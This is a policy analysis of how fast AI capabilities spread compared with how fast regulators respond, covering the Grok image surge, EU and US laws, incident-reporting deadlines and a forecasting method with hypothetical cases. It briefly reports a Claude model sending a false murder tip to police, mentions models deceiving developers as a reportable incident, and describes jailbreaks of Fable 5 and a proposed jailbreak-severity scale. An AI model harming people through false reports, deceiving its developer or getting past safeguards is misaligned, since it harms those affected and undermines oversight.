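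X published around 270,000 sexualised images a day over those 11 days. If regulators had acted as quickly as Italy did against DeepSeek, their order would have arrived on 8 January, the last day of the count, and prevented almost none of the images. An order within three days, like the US directive, could have stopped most of them.

But regulators had far more than 11 days' warning that people would use AI for this. DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, caused a scandal in June 2019. Most governments didn't use the next six and a half years to prepare an order that could stop this kind of abuse, and X's existing audience then turned it into a mass activity within days.

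### New duties

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal contained little about general-purpose models, so legislators had to add rules for them during the negotiations. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026.

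An amendment called the Digital Omnibus then postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The first group of duties will now apply 79 months after they were proposed, and the second group 87 months after.

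That may be fast enough for the effects these duties address. With the made-up lags used earlier, an institution that needs 79 months would be a year late for an effect that requires redesigned organisations, but four years early for one that requires permission and physical equipment.

The ban on nudification apps took much less time. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), it began to apply on 2 December 2026. That was about 11 months after the surge on X. Legislators could attach the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. They would probably have needed longer without a suitable bill already under discussion.

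US states have also passed narrower laws fairly quickly. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect just under a year after it was introduced. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so California had by then been working on the subject for about two years.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so anyone could probably download the equivalent of today's best closed model about a year before those measures began.

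### Enforcement

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, a week after it first contacted the company. It said at the time that the law requires it to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond in full before making a final decision. In February it announced tests of X and Grok using its own accounts. It also decided that the Online Safety Act didn't allow it to investigate xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open then.

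The European Commission opened its investigation of Grok under the EU's law on online platforms on 26 January, also after the worst 11 days were over.

Italy's case against OpenAI shows that a regulator can act quickly without securing a lasting penalty. The authority fined the company €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to legal scholars quoted by PPC Land (2026), the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, no other European data protection authority had reached a final decision about that period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

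Even so, the 2023 emergency order led OpenAI to change its product within a month. The Forum's article describes similar results in Ireland. In June 2024, the Irish data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. In August 2024, the authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

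Regulators can therefore change a company's behaviour long before they finish a case. The final decision still matters because it shows other companies exactly what the law requires and gives them more to fear from ignoring it.

### Reporting deadlines start at discovery

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines are short, but none starts when the incident happens.

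| Rule | When the clock starts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of the incident | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
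| EU code of practice, most advanced models | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's rule has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

The laws also cover only some incidents. California's definition covers only events such as a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police wouldn't have qualified.

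California's 15-day limit would not have made Anthropic report sooner, because it told the police nine days after it discovered the tip. A 72-hour limit would have cut six days from the 81 that passed before the police knew.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage developers from looking for incidents. If one developer searches hundreds of millions of records and another searches none, the first will have more to report and may look less safe. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring developers to search for incidents as well as report them. The EU code partly does this by asking developers to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases.

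Fast reports can't replace the monitoring that finds problems, but once one company has found a problem, a fast report can warn others to check their own systems.

### Preparing powers in advance

The most effective way to shorten response time is to pass the law before it is needed. In the earlier hypothetical example, an institution that took 30 months to respond was 22.5 months late for an effect that needs only a willing user. If 24 of those months went to passing a law, an institution that already had the legal power would need only six months and would be ready 1.5 months early.

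Regulators also need to be able to use their powers at short notice. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in the UK, but *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom told an audience in January that the case would have to clear a high bar. Courts have good reason to be careful about blocking a whole social network over one feature. A power to suspend only the photo-editing feature for two weeks would have been easier to justify and enough to interrupt the surge.

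Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in rules that are harder to use against it. But its complaint about the June directive is reasonable, because the letter didn't explain the government's concern in any detail and Anthropic had to work out what to fix.

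### Testing before release

App stores and clouds shorten the time between a model's release and its impacts, but not the time before release, when the model can be tested. Testing would have been particularly useful with Grok, because a tester could have found the problem in minutes by asking the feature to undress someone. EU law already requires very large platforms to assess risks before they launch a feature that could seriously affect those risks, and the Commission is investigating whether X did so.

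Less obvious faults can survive a lot of testing. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. The US government still ordered the model offline three days after release because of a technique someone else had found. Testers can measure a model's abilities fairly well, but a public release brings in far more people with different ideas about how to misuse it.

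After the June directive, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that, at the US administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Neither arrangement applies to a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

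### Rules that start at a threshold

Lawmakers can also write duties that start automatically when a product reaches a certain size. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, starting four months after the Commission designates them. The threshold spares small companies, but the rules would come too late for an app like DeepSeek's, which millions of people downloaded within days. They work better for new features on platforms that are already large. X had passed the threshold years before it introduced the photo feature, so the duties applied to the feature from its first day.

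A threshold based on capability can take effect before anyone uses the model. Laws often use computing power as a substitute for capability because it is easier to measure. SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as training them takes fewer calculations.

Testing for the ability itself would be better if regulators and companies could agree on what counts as dangerous. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. They propose judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique.

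Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration that Fable 5 produced for the Amazon researchers. If that is right, the technique would have scored low on the proposal's first question, and an agreed scale might have prevented the June directive. However, all the named companies sell AI models, so a regulator should check their scale before adopting it.

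### Orders to app stores, clouds and hosts

The channels that spread AI quickly also give regulators a small number of companies to contact. Apple and Google control the app stores on nearly all phones outside China, and a few cloud companies sell most business access to the leading models. A regulator that can't get an answer from a foreign developer may still be able to get the developer's app removed.

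The main gap in the DeepSeek case was that removing the app didn't close the website. Blocking the website would have stopped more people, though not everyone. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that use of tools for bypassing blocks rose in Italy after OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there.

Regulators could order companies to stop running open-weight models for customers. But dozens of companies sell access to these models, and many are outside any one regulator's jurisdiction. Such an order could still stop many casual users, who don't have the equipment to run a large model themselves, but it wouldn't stop a capable criminal group with its own chips.

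Orders through these channels can also affect far more people than the regulator intends. The June directive covered foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. Developers could prepare for narrower orders by building ways to switch off a single feature, or to block a single country or group of unverified accounts. Checking more users' identities would make such orders more precise but reduce their privacy.

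Restrictions on one company's models become less useful as other companies catch up. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Srinivas Mukkamala of the security company Securin argues that governments should worry less about who can use a particular model and more about what attackers could hit. He wants them to test power grids, hospitals and government networks as an attacker would, and repair the weak points. These repairs would help protect against attacks using any model, including one regulators don't know about, but they take longer than issuing an order to an app store.

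### The case against acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that still applies to most of these choices. When a technology is new, a government can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to harm.

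Existing digital infrastructure makes the first half of the dilemma worse, because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone has studied it. It makes the second half easier for hosted models, because the developer can still change or withdraw the product after it has spread. A government can therefore wait for somewhat better evidence about a hosted model than about an open-weight one, except when the harm happens quickly and can't be undone, as with the images on X.

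Acting early risks mistaken rules. The EU first drafted the AI Act around a list of uses, then had to rework it when general-purpose chatbots arrived. A mistaken emergency order does less harm because a government can lift it within weeks, but it still hurts some people. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after they lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Some of the people who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 were using it to defend computer systems, although the directive let them keep using older models.

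Early control can also put too much power in a few hands. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle release permits more easily than a university or start-up. A government that decides who counts as a trusted partner can favour its friends. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, but couldn't check because the government kept its reasons secret.

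These objections are strongest against permanent rules and secret orders, and weaker against a short suspension of a single feature if the regulator has to publish its evidence and the suspension ends automatically unless a court extends it. Losing Grok's photo editor for two weeks would have been a minor inconvenience for X's users, even if the regulator had been wrong.

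## How should a forecaster estimate the warning time for a particular capability?

A forecaster can usefully estimate warning time for one capability and one effect at a time. In the three made-up cases below, the warning time is just over a year for a coding agent, just over four years for a hospital's diagnostic system, and nine and a half years for a household robot.

### The method

The forecaster starts by naming a measurable effect, such as software firms hiring a fifth fewer junior programmers than in 2025, because a vague one like "AI changes programming" has no particular date.

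The next step is to choose the sign that marks the start of the warning time. A sensible rule is to use the first result that outsiders have checked, or could check from the developer's description. This choice affects how much of the wait counts as warning, but not when the effect arrives. Estimates for different capabilities are comparable only if they follow the same rule.

The forecaster then gives each of the four lags a central estimate, a low value and a high value. The low value can be set to leave a one-in-ten chance of a shorter lag, and the high value a one-in-ten chance of a longer one. Past cases are a good starting point, but they need adjusting for what has changed, such as whether users already have an older version.

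Some of the work can happen at the same time. For example, a hospital may be able to test a system on old scans while the regulator reviews it. The forecaster subtracts this overlap from the total.

Adding up all the low values and all the high values gives too wide a range, because the four lags are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If the lags are independent, the forecaster can roughly estimate the upper end by squaring the distance from each central estimate to its high value, summing the squares, and adding the square root of that sum to the central total. For the lower end, the forecaster uses the distances to the low values and subtracts the square root instead. If one cause, such as a shortage of technical staff, could stretch several lags together, the true range is wider than this method gives.

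The last step is to compare the total with the response time.

### Three worked cases

The coding agent reaches firms through APIs they already use, and the effect is the drop in junior hiring described above. A training agency needs 24 months to redesign its courses.

The diagnostic system helps decide which scans doctors read first. Waiting times change visibly once a quarter of hospitals rely on it. A health ministry needs 36 months to settle who is liable for mistakes.

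The robot does housework, and paid cleaning work falls visibly once one home in ten has a robot. The government needs 60 months to write safety and insurance rules.

All the figures are hypothetical and in months, with low and high values in brackets.

| | Coding agent | Diagnostic system | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to release | 1 (0–3) | 12 (6–24) | 18 (9–36) |
| Release to access | 0.5 (0–1) | 3 (1–6) | 84 (60–110) |
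| Access to routine use | 9 (3–18) | 30 (18–48) | 6 (2–12) |
| Use to visible effect | 6 (3–12) | 12 (6–24) | 12 (6–24) |
| Overlap | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| **Warning time** | **13.5 (7–25)** | **51 (36–76)** | **114 (88–148)** |
| Response time | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Slack** | **−10.5** | **15** | **54** |
| Warning time if access is instant | 13 | 48 | 36 |
| Slack if access is instant | −11 | 12 | −24 |

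For the coding agent, the longest lag is the nine months that programming teams take to change how they work. Coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread, but nine months is a shorter estimate because these firms already use an older agent. Existing channels have removed nearly all of the access lag, and removing the rest would save only half a month. The training agency has little more than a one-in-ten chance of being ready in time. To improve this estimate, the forecaster should study how quickly teams change, since that lag accounts for most of the uncertainty.

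The diagnostic system's longest lag is the 30 months in which hospitals test it on their own patients, approve it and train staff. If the supplier of a hospital's record-keeping software could add the system overnight, the warning time would fall by only three months. The ministry would probably still be ready, though only just if the warning time were near the low end of its range.

For the robot, manufacturing takes far longer than anything else. In a country with 130 million homes, putting a robot in one home in ten takes 13 million robots. If factories make 100,000 in the first year and double their output every year, they will reach that number in about seven years. If output triples every year, they will take about five years, and if it grows by 60% a year, just over nine. Early buyers use their robots routinely while the factories are still making the rest, so routine use adds no time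 to the total.

Instant access would make the biggest difference to the robot, turning four and a half years of slack into a two-year shortfall. The first household robots won't have instant access because they have to be physically delivered. But once millions of homes have one, the manufacturer can add a new skill through a software update, so a forecast for that skill should use an access lag close to the coding agent's.

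### Where estimates go wrong

The growth curve of AI as a whole doesn't show how fast businesses that already pay for AI will upgrade, though forecasters can easily use it that way. An S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fitted to Ramp's data suggests that about 80% of US businesses will be paying for AI by 2028, but this is a forecast of first purchases. It is also a mistake to apply the speed of an upgrade to a hospital that has no AI supplier yet.

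User counts are a poor measure of impact because they can understate or overstate it. Epoch AI estimates, based on a statement by Sam Altman, that OpenAI's systems may have processed up to 20 times as many tokens per user in late 2024 as in late 2023, while the number of ChatGPT users grew no more than threefold. But heavy use isn't always productive. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are much better, but the trial is still a good reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

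Lags also change over time. For example, open-weight models now trail closed ones in cybersecurity by less than they did in 2025. When a lag has been shrinking, the forecaster should lower the bottom of the range further than the latest figure suggests.

A forecaster should also estimate the number of cases in the busiest month, because a correct date for the first cases can still mislead if many users are affected at once. Suppose a million people start using a new AI companion, and 1% of them eventually need help from a counselling service that can take 500 new cases a month. If people start evenly over two years, about 417 a month need help, which the service can handle. If they all start on the same day and the problems take equally long to develop in each person, 10,000 people need help at once and the last of them wait 20 months. The first cases arrive on the same date in both scenarios.

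### When the next model arrives too soon

AI models are improving so quickly that a new one may come out before an organisation has adapted to the last. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which have checkable answers.

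At this rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. In the nine months that programming teams take to adopt the coding agent, the best models' horizons would become 5.7 times as long. Teams would also have several new models to choose from, given that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Suppose a bank takes six months to test a model. It begins with one released that day, and when it finishes, it starts testing the newest model available. If it restarted its tests whenever a new model came out, it might never finish them. Its staff will always be using a model at least six to twelve months old, with a horizon between a third and a tenth of the best available. Each time the bank upgrades, the horizon roughly triples, and much of the work of connecting AI to its systems carries over. Slow adopters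 therefore get fewer but larger changes, so an effect the forecaster expected to build up gradually may come in jumps.

Fast progress can also be a reason to wait. Suppose connecting AI to a firm's systems would take 24 months if the firm started today, and that this time halves with each year it waits. A firm that waits t months finishes after t + 24 × 2^(−t/12) months. If it waits nearly six months, it finishes as early as possible, after about 23 months instead of 24, and does almost seven months less work. But if many firms reason this way, a forecaster will see no adoption for half a year and then many firms starting at once.

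The doubling time METR reports seems fairly solid for the kind of tasks METR tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizons are much less reliable as a guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At the pace of progress on METR's chart, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,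 tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Upgrades still help with suitable work. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 made in eight.

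AI has progressed fastest on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, which may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

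Deciding which work to give an AI system, and who is responsible when it goes wrong, also takes judgement that is hard to check. Organisations are therefore unlikely to speed up as much as the models do. A forecaster who repeats these estimates every year should probably shorten the nine-month estimate for programming teams each time, but change the 30-month estimate for hospitals much less.

### What have forecasters expected?

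Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They name the speed of diffusion as one of three "cruxes", or disagreements that lead experts to different forecasts. Some experts side with Aschenbrenner, who expects very capable AI to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption, and others with Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't.

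Sarma and colleagues think that evidence from today's AI may not settle this, because both sides can explain why fast sign-ups have had little effect on national productivity. The obstacles could be lasting, or firms could still be reorganising, as factories once did around electric motors.

Narrower forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected them since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. The table compares some recent forecasts, mostly from LEAP, with what happened.

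| Measure | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a hard programming test | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work hours that involve generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
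| US work hours that involve generative AI, 2027 | 8% | 5.3% in August 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The next three outcomes come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The forecasts for work hours come from *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes LEAP's results. The August 2026 figure is from the Harvard tracker.

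Forecasters expected progress on the programming test to come years later than it did, but their forecasts of use at work were much closer. Todd adds that most of them, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. *Assessing near-term accuracy* found a similar result for capabilities in an earlier forecasting tournament. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

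Moving every forecast earlier to correct for this would be a mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the two aren't strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks by then.

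LEAP's median expert expects 18% of US work hours to involve generative AI in 2030, while the public expects 10%. The share was 4.1% in November 2024. If it keeps growing as it did up to the end of 2025, it will reach about 30% in 2030, but at its average growth rate up to August 2026, it will reach 10%. The August figure may be a blip, but adding nine months of data cut this simple projection by two thirds, so a forecaster should give a range at least as wide as 10% to 30%.

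Driverless cars are one example of physical equipment. The median expert on the panel expects them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. To reach that level, their share would have to double about once a year, the same pace as robot production in the worked case.

### Indicators to track

Annual reports are useful for checking a forecast but come too late to guide one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, for instance, estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators that are updated more often, because each has different flaws.

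| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | Where to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | When a capability will appear | METR's time horizons page | Mostly software tasks |
| Gap between open and closed models | When anyone can download it | AISI's and Epoch AI's reports | Few tests of long tasks |
| Launch-day availability, prices and retirement dates | Release to access | Developers' documentation and changelogs | Doesn't measure use |
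| Each model's share of tokens | Upgrade lag | OpenRouter's rankings | Mainly developers |
| Business spending on AI | Paid adoption | Ramp's data on its customers | Leans towards technology firms |
| Share of work hours that involve AI | Access to routine use | Harvard's GenAI Adoption Tracker | Workers estimate their own use |
| Share of firms using AI | Access to routine use | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Counts small and large firms equally |
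| Applications to start a business | Early economic effects | Census Bureau's business formation data | Many never hire anyone |
| Jobs gained and lost at workplaces | Later economic effects | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Arrives months late |
| Reported harms | Use to visible harm | AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | Depends on press coverage |

Business applications may show an effect before employment figures do. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI helps most with starting a business. But as of March 2026, the latest month in their data, jobs at new workplaces had not grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI.

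It also helps to decide in advance which results would make an estimate out of date. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slow forecasts once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, then by about May 2027 models will complete half of the two-week projects (80 hours of work) they attempt. For the coding agent, the forecaster could revisit the nine-month estimate if most customers move to a new agent within a month. For the hospital system, a change in how regulators approve updates would matter more than any new model.
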